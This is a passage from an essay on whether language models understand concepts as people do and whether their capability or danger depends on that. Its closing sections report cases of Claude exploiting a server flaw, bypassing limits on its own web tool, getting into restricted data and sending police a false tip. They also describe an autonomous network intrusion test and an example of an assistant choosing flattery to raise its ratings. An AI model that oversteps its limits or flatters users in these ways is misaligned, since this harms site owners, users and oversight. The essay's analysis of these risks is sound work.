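| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

For pitch and consonants, Marjieh and colleagues collected new human data and compared the judgments of one half of the participants with those of the other. The two halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, and GPT-4 matched human judgments about as well as the halves matched each other. Its lower score for consonants may therefore mostly reflect disagreement among people. The scores for taste and timbre are harder to interpret without a similar check.

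The models might have reached these answers in a very different way from people. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers, so a model could estimate similarity by arithmetic. GPT-4 rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, but when asked why, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which music textbooks explain. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of a human-like mechanism, though it still supports Marjieh and colleagues' conclusion that text contains at least this much information about perception.

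GPT-4 and people also named 330 colour samples by choosing from 15 colour words. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues in a similar way when prompted in Russian. In English, its names agreed with people's at 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0. Two groups of English speakers agreed with each other at about 0.75. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent choice for 46 samples but people's for only 15.

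### The senses and movement in ordinary words

To study a larger vocabulary, researchers use norms, published collections of human ratings. The Lancaster norms record how strongly people experience thousands of concepts through each sense and through actions of body parts such as the hand or foot. The Glasgow norms cover features such as emotion and concreteness. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed strongly with people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less on sensory and motor ones. An earlier version of their study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that models can learn about emotion from language alone but get "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge" from it.

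One possible reason is that people seldom write down what every reader already knows from having a body. A recipe may describe how a sauce should taste, but it rarely mentions which muscles the cook uses to stir it. If that is the reason, pictures should help models with visual features more than with movement.

The evidence is mixed on whether training on images brings models' meanings closer to people's. The 2023 version suggests that it may have done so for GPT-4, but that adding more kinds of sensory input may not steadily improve the match. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which pictures should not affect. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger models' word ratings were closer to people's, but GPT-4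 did better than the newer GPT-4o, and every model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images, because the models also differed in size and in the text they learned from. To isolate it, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their training included images. The norms are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids both problems by predicting its new ratings from simple word vectors instead of asking a large model.

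*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 newer models by repeating two experiments in which people had listed properties of concepts. For "freedom", a person might list open spaces, a feeling of relief or the right to vote. The models differed from people by a large and consistent amount in how they grounded abstract concepts. Xu and colleagues found that models matched people best on abstract features, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can give "freedom" a human-like score for pleasantness and still list different properties than people do when asked what freedom involves. The paper also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to the senses, inner states and social life in two Gemma 3 models, so a model may contain such information without using it as people do.

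### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Dolan (2026) uses this pair in *Human brains track who did what to whom* to introduce a brain-imaging study of how people and models represent such differences. For the study, reported in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18, with many words shared within each set. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

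Thirty people read the sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow across the brain. For each pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were, and compared the results with four kinds of model:

- the average of the sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order
- five transformers, which are networks built around attention, as current language models are
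- a graph that links the concepts in the sentence by their relations
- a hybrid with a separate vector for each role, such as who acts and who is acted on

Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were. The table gives correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same set, where shared words help least. The brain results come from regions that process language.

| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
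|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, on average | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with separate roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations arise in the same way as Model B's. The averaged word vectors of two sentences with swapped roles are almost identical, but the brain responds to the sentences quite differently. The transformers did better than the averaged word vectors, but their representations of swapped sentences were still too similar. Most layers of Llama 3, a larger model, also gave negative correlations.

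Fodor and colleagues emphasise that transformers can nonetheless represent who did what and use that information. GPT-4 supplied the role labels for the hybrid, the model that matched the brain best. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a sentence's vector has 100 entries, each 1 or −1, and only two of them record who bit whom. Swapping the dog and the man flips those two entries and leaves the other 98 unchanged. The cosine, the usual measure of similarity, is then (98 − 2)/100 = 0.96, so the two sentences look nearly identical. A probe that read those two entries could still tell the sentences apart every time, and so could later layers of the model. Overall similarity shows how much of a representation a distinction takes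 up, which can be very little even when the model relies on it.

The brain results also call for caution, because the correlations are small and people's own similarity ratings barely correlated with brain activity on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A reviewer of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, notes that visual differences between sentences might affect the results, and that changing the measure of similarity can turn a positive correlation negative. The hybrid's correlation stayed positive under every combination of measure and control, which is more convincing evidence of its advantage than any single figure.

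Other studies have found closer matches between brains and models. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* (2026) describes one in which people listened to a story and their later brain responses matched a model's deeper layers. But in an ordinary story, sentences with different meanings usually contain different words. When Fodor and colleagues included all 5,778 sentence pairs, most of which shared few words, every model correlated positively with brain activity, and the transformers did no better than averaged word vectors. Murphy (2026) writes in *No country for old linguists* that even a close match does not show that brains and models share a mechanism, since different processes can produce similar patterns.

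### Do different models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the structure of the world shapes what any good learner learns, models should grow more alike as they improve, whatever data they learn from. The name compares text and pictures to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things.

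Their main evidence compares language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model finds the k other images it represents as most similar. A language model does the same with the captions. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better. Their score is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, so with k = 10, two shared neighbours give 0.2. The highest score was only about 0.16, and they leave open whether this is strong agreement or whether major differences remain to be explained.

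They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which certain learners represent a and b so that

similarity(a, b) = log(P(a | b) / P(a)) + constant

Here P(a | b) is the probability of observing a near b. As an invented example, if "blue" appears in 1% of passages but in 4% of those that mention the sky, the first term is log 4, or about 1.39. If blue things and skies appear together in photographs in the same proportions, a vision model arrives at the same number.

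The proof requires each event to correspond to exactly one description and one picture, with no information lost. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the evidence shows vision and language models agreeing only about broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A larger collection makes the test stricter, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because agreement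 between two models of the same kind stayed stable. They also found that agreement increases with better language models but levels off for recent ones.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that some measures of similarity depend on network size. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

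Two papers from November 2026 are more favourable. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that newer language models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, though language and vision models still agree much less than two models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including for words not used in the fitting. Adding a rotated direction to an image generator's text input changed the object in the picture. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between tables, because the second system could use directions taken from the first.

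Some convergence therefore seems well supported, at least for broad categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. Models may be converging on human habits of attention as well as on facts about the world, because people wrote the text and took most of the photographs used to train them.

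### Likeness and correctness

In these studies, how human-like a model's concepts appear depends on the domain. GPT-4's judgements of pitch matched people's about as closely as people's match one another's, but its English colour names did not match as closely. The result can also depend on whether researchers compare a model's ratings, the properties it lists or its activations.

A model that matches human ratings more closely is not always better. Suppose most people rate whales as more similar to sharks than to cows. If a model rated animals by ancestry, its ratings would differ from theirs, but they would correctly reflect that whales are more closely related to cows.

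For some words, using them correctly is partly a matter of agreeing with other people. English speakers' use of "turquoise", for example, determines which shades it covers, so if GPT-4 applies it to many shades that most speakers call something else, GPT-4 is using the word wrongly. How far the same holds for moral words such as "harm" is a separate question.

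## Whether capability depends on human-like understanding

If a language model's concepts differ from people's, this might limit what the model can do, or it might make no difference. People who think that only results matter rely on three separate arguments:

- **Substitution:** "Does it understand?" is too vague to answer, so people should ask what the system can do.
- **Identity:** A system that used language with complete success would thereby understand it, so there would be nothing further to ask.
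- **Independence:** Different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so a model without human-like understanding could still do whatever people can do.

A follower of Searle could hold that language models understand nothing and still expect them to outperform people at every task.

### Asking what the system does

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later compared the question to asking whether submarines can swim. The answer depends only on how English speakers use "swim", and it doesn't affect whether a submarine can cross the ocean.

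Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends Turing's approach. A judge responds to what a system writes and usually knows nothing about the processing behind it. People judge one another's intelligence in the same way, without examining each other's neurons. Rapaport concludes that how a system passes the Turing test is irrelevant to the judge. But he distinguishes credulous judges, who chat with a system and take its answers at face value, from incredulous ones, who probe it for weaknesses. He thinks current models satisfy only the credulous judges.

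Rapaport lists 18 things an incredulous judge might look for, including memory, initiative and a concern for truth. Some describe a system's parts instead of its output. For instance, he objects that models draw inferences without a "reasoning module", and so can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth. By his own argument, a missing module should matter only if the output suffers. He also writes that there is no evidence that models can make and carry out their own plans, though he warns that the list may date quickly. His point about planning is now out of date. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, describes asking Claude to rewrite the main result of a paper on financial mathematics as a proof that a computer could check. Claude worked almost non-stop for three weeks and wrote over 100,000 lines, though it needed "numerous encouragements to keep going".

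The substitution argument is a good way to end a dispute that is only about a word, but people often use "understand" to make predictions. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, observes that people who say AI can't really think usually infer that it will never discover anything new, or that it will fail whenever it must reason about an unfamiliar case. Masley thinks this makes it important to decide whether models think, but it could equally be a reason to drop the word and test the predictions.

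However, nobody can test a model on every case, so how it works internally still matters for predicting what it will do in untested ones. Similarly, a navy that doesn't care whether submarines "swim" still wants to know how the hull is built before sending one deeper than any test dive. Turing's replacement of "Can machines think?" with a behavioral test avoids the question of what "think" means, but it leaves open how the machine produces its behavior.

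### Whether complete success would be understanding

The identity argument applies the ability-based account of understanding to an extreme case, a system that used words correctly in every possible situation and could answer every follow-up question. Nobody could find a mistake it had made, so it is hard to say what it would have failed to understand.

Block's conversation machine seems to be a counterexample, but its success is incomplete because its stored conversations last only an hour. No finite table can cover conversations of every length, so a system that never failed would have to produce its replies in some other way.

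Experience is a bigger problem for the identity argument. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, give the example of a tickle. A model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one, and critics say that understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation. A defender would reply that a system that could answer every question about tickling would lack nothing. The two sides can agree about everything the system can do, so their disagreement has no bearing on capability.

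The argument also affects what counts as a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored almost as well as people, but researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

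The model's reliance on the word "not" was a shortcut because it stopped working when the questions changed. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if a model's correlations gave it abilities equivalent to human understanding. It would not, because a shortcut by definition produces right answers without the ability. But no finite set of tests can show that a system will always succeed, so the identity argument can't establish that any existing model understands.

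### Reaching the same ability by other means

The independence argument is the most directly relevant to capability, and it does not depend on models understanding anything. A 2026 comment in *Nature* argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. "Human-level" describes a system's performance, and a system could perform at that level without working the way people do.

People can have an ability without the usual kind of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate accurately but gives them no conceptual understanding. They also point to AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as machines that seem to have an "alien" form of intuition.

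People who expect a lack of understanding to limit models are relying on an argument like this:

1. No language model has human-like understanding.
2. A certain ability requires human-like understanding.
3. So no language model will have that ability.

If a model has the ability, at least one premise is false, but its success doesn't show which. Someone who thinks capability doesn't depend on human-like understanding rejects the second premise. Someone else could reject the first and say that the model had human-like understanding. To choose between them, researchers have to find out how the model does the task. They have done this for the small network that learned clock arithmetic. It adds numbers by adding angles, which is clearly a different mechanism from the one people use. Researchers have no comparably complete account of how a large model proves a theorem.

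### The bear and the sum

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, describes how Bender and Koller tested their octopus argument on GPT-2 in an appendix to their 2020 paper. Besides the bear attack, they gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

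The forecast about arithmetic failed the same year it was made. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when the prompt included some worked examples. GPT-3 is a fairer test of the forecast than today's chatbots, which are no longer "pure" language models because of post-training.

Today's models also give sensible advice about bears, but this reveals less than their ability to do sums. The octopus had seen only the messages of two people, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal of advice on surviving bear attacks, which the model could adapt. Success at sums is harder to explain this way, because most sums of long numbers appear nowhere in the training text.

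Bender and Koller could say that arithmetic turned out not to require meaning, as they suggested about translation. In that case, the absence of meaning does not predict failure at arithmetic, although their example was meant to show that it does.

Others made similar forecasts. Floridi and Chiriatti wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 had failed their tests of semantics, mathematics and ethics. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply that found significant flaws in those tests, reports that they called it "uninformed science fiction" to see the model as the beginning of a general form of AI. Mitchell and Krakauer quote an opinion piece saying that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. That forecast is harder to check because the leading models now also learn from images and from feedback on tasks.

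Enthusiasts also made mistakes. Mitchell and Krakauer report the slogan "Scale is all you need", but developers have since relied heavily on other methods, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A few well-remembered failed forecasts show that it is risky to infer a particular inability from a general claim that models lack meaning, though they are not a fair sample of all forecasts.

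### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest case that capability doesn't depend on human-like understanding, because a proof can be correct whatever its author understood. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. They would accept the same proof whether it was written by a mathematician, written by a language model or generated at random.

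In late 2026 an AI system settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, rules that transform vectors while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace, such as a line through the origin, is invariant if the operator keeps every vector in the subspace within it. For example, the operator that turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y) leaves the horizontal axis invariant, because it turns (x, 0) into (2x, 0). With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where vectors have lengths and angles.

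The answer is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on a Spanish mathematics blog, explains the result. On 14 November an internal research version of Claude found an operator T on ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. T never stretches vectors by more than a fixed factor, and it has this property for every closed subspace M:

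if T(M) ⊆ M, then M = {0} or M = ℓ²

"Closed" means that M contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its vectors. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the company posted the five-page proof on 2 December.

Nine days before finding the proof, Claude had read a construction it could build on, from an OpenAI result on an easier problem. Both that construction and Claude's use finite-dimensional blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small perturbations and takes the limit as the blocks grow.

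Human experts had made mistakes on the same problem, which shows that human understanding of a subject does not guarantee a correct proof. In 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo, who had helped to solve a more general version of the problem in the 1980s, claimed the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces in 2023.

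*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding Claude's formal proof and running it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. As a control, the auditors deleted the requirement that M be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the proof.

A second result came from computer science. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect any network. For example, if cables between three towns would cost £1 million, £2 million and £3 million, the cheapest choice is the first two, which connect all the towns for £3 million. The number of steps the algorithm takes is proportional to the number of possible cables. An earlier algorithm achieved this speed by making random choices, but the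 new one makes none. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified the work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related network problem, also acknowledges Astra's help with some of its proofs.

A proof can be correct before anybody has read it. When the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, he released millions of lines of Lean code but no written paper. The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, so somebody reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. The person supervising the model may not understand the subject either.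 Traytel, for example, calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics.

These results contradict the prediction that a model will never discover anything new. They don't show whether Claude's grasp of operators resembles a mathematician's, and the proof checker doesn't show how Claude found the argument. But a computer could try only a tiny fraction of all possible five-page texts, so something in the model must have directed the search towards promising constructions. This is good evidence that Claude functionally understands that part of mathematics, whatever the mechanism.

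### Answers that are cheap to check

A reliable checker can also make up for an unreliable author. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The checker throws away the failures, and the user sees only a correct proof. Without a checker, the user would have 500 answers and no way to find the few good ones. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but the example shows why success at proving theorems does not imply that a model is right most of the time.

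Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't verify everything. A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that it doesn't show that the statement "means what you think it means". If a model set out to prove a theorem about Hilbert spaces but defined them too broadly, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof therefore unpacked every definition in the formal statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces. A person or system must understand the statement well enough to do this.

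The same gap between a formal goal and the intended one appears in optimisation. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested the model on open problems from public collections, such as scheduling and network design. For each problem, Astra had to find a good solution and prove a limit on how good any solution could be. For example, if it found a schedule that cost £100 and proved that no schedule could cost less, that schedule was optimal. Rybin found that a single Astra agent outperformed all software designed by people, usually within an hour.

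Rybin then gave Astra a small neural network for recognising images and asked it to minimise a formula that combined the network's errors on its training images with a penalty for large weights. Astra reduced the formula's value, and the network classified every training image correctly, but only 70% of new images, against 85% for a baseline. Rybin had framed the task as one of finding bounds and did not ask for accuracy on new images, so this isn't evidence that Astra misunderstood the request. It does show that a high score on a checkable goal can come with a poor result on the goal people usually care about.

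| Task | How to check the answer | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Optimisation | Compare the solution with the proven limit | Whether the formula captures what people want |
| Software | Run tests | Inputs that the tests don't include |
| Advice on a career or an illness | Wait for the outcome | What would have happened with different advice |

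The further down the table a task is, the more a user has to trust the model's answer without checking it. Models' results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that they can solve very hard problems, but much weaker evidence that their answers are reliable when they can't be checked.

### Cases nobody has tested

For those answers, people have to extrapolate from cases they can check. Suppose a tester draws n cases at random from those a model will meet in use, and the model gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

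p ≈ 3 / n

So after 3,000 successes the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In a million uses, that still allows up to 1,000 failures. The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, so it no longer applies if people start to use the model for something new.

The best objection to judging systems by results alone is that two systems can have the same record on every test and behave differently elsewhere, and knowing how they work can reveal the difference in advance. Anyone who knows how LOOK-UP and EQUATION work can predict that LOOK-UP will fail between its table's entries and that EQUATION will do badly with a feather. Similarly, tests of whether the taxi-route model had a consistent map revealed a weakness that ordinary measures of its accuracy had not shown.

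A system's performance on new cases can be evidence of how it works inside. *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, a blog post by jacktlab, develops this idea from a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Box A has two buttons, and pressing either one sends box B a string of 10,000 bits that is different every time. Each string contains an English sentence. One button sends sentences that are true according to box A's database, and the other sends false ones. Box B translates each sentence, checks it against its own database, and flashes red for one button and green for the other. Scientists who trace the circuits without knowing about the sentences cannot find what the red strings have in common.

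Suppose that a visitor correctly predicts the colour for 95% of new strings. He is much more likely to have found the rule than to be simulating millions of circuits in his head. Jacktlab applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing, as Søgaard does, that they are too small to have memorised their training text. On this view, the most efficient way to predict what people will write is to model what they mean.

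This inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones, because shortcuts also work on new cases that share the same regularities. Success on cases chosen to defeat the likely shortcuts is better evidence. Looking inside the model helps most when nobody can think of such cases, or when testing them would be dangerous or expensive.

### The right mechanism or a human one

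The argument from untested cases shows that a system needs a mechanism that works on the cases it will encounter, but the mechanism need not be human-like. The clock-arithmetic network adds reliably by a method people don't use, while people who understand addition still make mistakes.

Human-like understanding would have the advantage of making a system easier to predict, but predictability does not increase what the system can do. People have long experience of how other people go wrong, so they could often guess where a human-like system would fail, and exams designed for people would remain valid. With a system unlike people, testers have to discover the pattern of errors, as the research on potemkins and *Humanity's First Exam* set out to do.

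Some abilities do depend on applying words as people do. Using "turquoise" correctly, for example, means using it for the same colors people do. A model that sorts customers' complaints has to know what customers would count as "damaged", but it could make that judgment by a different mechanism from theirs, and without ever having owned anything.

Mitchell and Krakauer propose that there are several modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. The human mode needs little data, prefers simple models and relies on cause and effect. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's complicated system of circles to Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity. Language models rely on statistical correlations on a vast scale. Mitchell and Krakauer expect language models to do best on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is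 limited and causal mechanisms are strong.

The mathematics of 2026 does not fit that division well. Claude could draw on decades of published work, but nobody had recorded the answer to the invariant subspace problem, and the proof depends on a compact, five-page construction. The proposal that there are several modes of understanding does not depend on the division, and one model may use more than one mode. Which one it uses may depend on details of its design, as results from the orbit-prediction models suggest.

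## Whether danger depends on understanding

If a model can prove theorems without human-like understanding, it may also be able to do damage without it. Yet many people judge a system's safety by whether it understands. Some conclude that a system that only imitates thought can't be a threat, and others that a system that understands people will treat them well.

### From behaviour to harm

The argument that danger does not depend on understanding is short:

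1. The harm a system does depends on its outputs and the circumstances in which it produces them.
2. Two systems that always produce the same outputs in the same circumstances do the same harm.
3. So a model that always behaves as if it had a harmful goal is as dangerous as one that really has the goal.

A heat-seeking missile doesn't understand what an aircraft is, but a pilot who doubts that it "wants" to hit him has just as much reason to avoid it. Similarly, someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that a model's outputs are meaningless should still worry about a model that can send emails, because recipients will read and act on them.

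The argument is sound, but a lot depends on the word "always". Suppose a chatbot threatens a user in the middle of a story they are writing together. If it is only continuing the story, the threats should stop when the user changes the subject. If it has something that works like a lasting goal, it should pursue that goal in other conversations too, with whatever tools it has. Whether a model "really" has a goal can therefore be a practical question about how far a pattern of behaviour extends. Once researchers know that, it makes no difference to the danger whether a real desire also lies behind the pattern.

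### Two events from 2026

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test that measured danger in this way. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in, and asked OpenAI's models to break in without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹²), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions was probably higher.

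The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company, but they have nothing to do with understanding. People have the same reason to improve their defences whether they think Astra understands networks or only imitates people who do.

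The other event came in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

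*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A language model can't have seen anyone in the area, so the sentence was either false or, on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, meaningless. A detective who took it seriously would have wasted the same amount of time in both cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic could do this without first deciding whether Claude understood the tip.

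### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict what a system will do without first deciding whether it has a mind. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, someone would calculate what the electric currents in the machine will do, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, they would read the program and assume it works as intended. From the intentional stance, they would treat the computer as a player who wants to win and can see the board, and predict that it will take an undefended queen.

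The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

The method is useful for language models that act on a computer because it predicts behaviour that nobody has listed in advance. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute described the models attacking Zero Energy as forming hypotheses and running experiments. A defender who accepts this description will expect such a model to try another route when one fails, and so won't rely on blocking just one.

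The third step is the hardest. Suppose a company asks a model to collect figures that a website charges a fee for. If the model's only goal is to finish the task, it will look for a way around the fee. If it also has the goal of respecting the website's rules, it will stop and tell the user. Both descriptions fit everything the model did on earlier tasks where no rule stood in its way. Cases like those in Anthropic's report are informative because the two descriptions predict different behavior, and at least in those cases, the more reassuring prediction was wrong.

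The first step can fail as well. No set of beliefs and wants would make "France" a sensible answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" When a machine breaks down, Dennett advises falling back on the physical stance and looking at what is happening inside it. For a language model, that means examining the activations that led it to answer from the grammar of the question. The potemkin results suggest that developers will have to do this more often for language models than they would for people.

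Dennett also made a stronger claim, that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Block's conversation machine was meant to refute views of this kind, since anyone could predict its replies by asking what Aunt Bertha would say. People who only want to predict a model can use the stance without settling this dispute, just as a pilot can release a flare to draw a missile away without deciding whether the missile has beliefs.

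### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether understanding people very well would make a model safe. Their argument began before language models could hold a conversation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building. He can't explain to the device what he wants, so he specifies that her body should get far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her out, which satisfies his specification exactly. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and if he ruled those out, there would be something else he had forgotten. Yudkowsky concludes that what people want is too complicated to describe briefly.

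One objection is that the device is stupid, and that a machine clever enough to be dangerous should also be clever enough to know that the man wanted his mother safe. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), Rob Bensinger agrees that a very intelligent system would work out what its makers had meant, but argues that it would still act on the goals it has. Knowing that its makers intended different goals gives it no reason to adopt them. The makers also have to set the first goals while the system is still too simple to understand what they want, and by the time it understands, it may be pursuing something else.

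Con artists show that the two can come apart in people, since they often understand what their victims want extremely well. Decision theory makes the same separation. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum is over possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that a leads to o, and U(o) is how much the agent values o. Learning about people improves the estimates of P. It doesn't change U.

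Better understanding can make behaviour worse. Suppose an assistant values only the rating a user gives it, from 1 to 5. An honest answer reliably gets a 4. Flattery gets a 5 if the user believes it and a 1 if not. If the assistant understands the user poorly, its flattery has a 50% chance of working, for an expected rating of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so it answers honestly. If it understands the user well, its flattery has a 90% chance of working, for an expected rating of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so it flatters. Real language models may not maximise a single quantity like this, but they are known to flatter users. Chen and colleagues list flattery among the reasons why talking to a chatbot can be a misleading way to judge what it understands.

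### What GPT-4 changed

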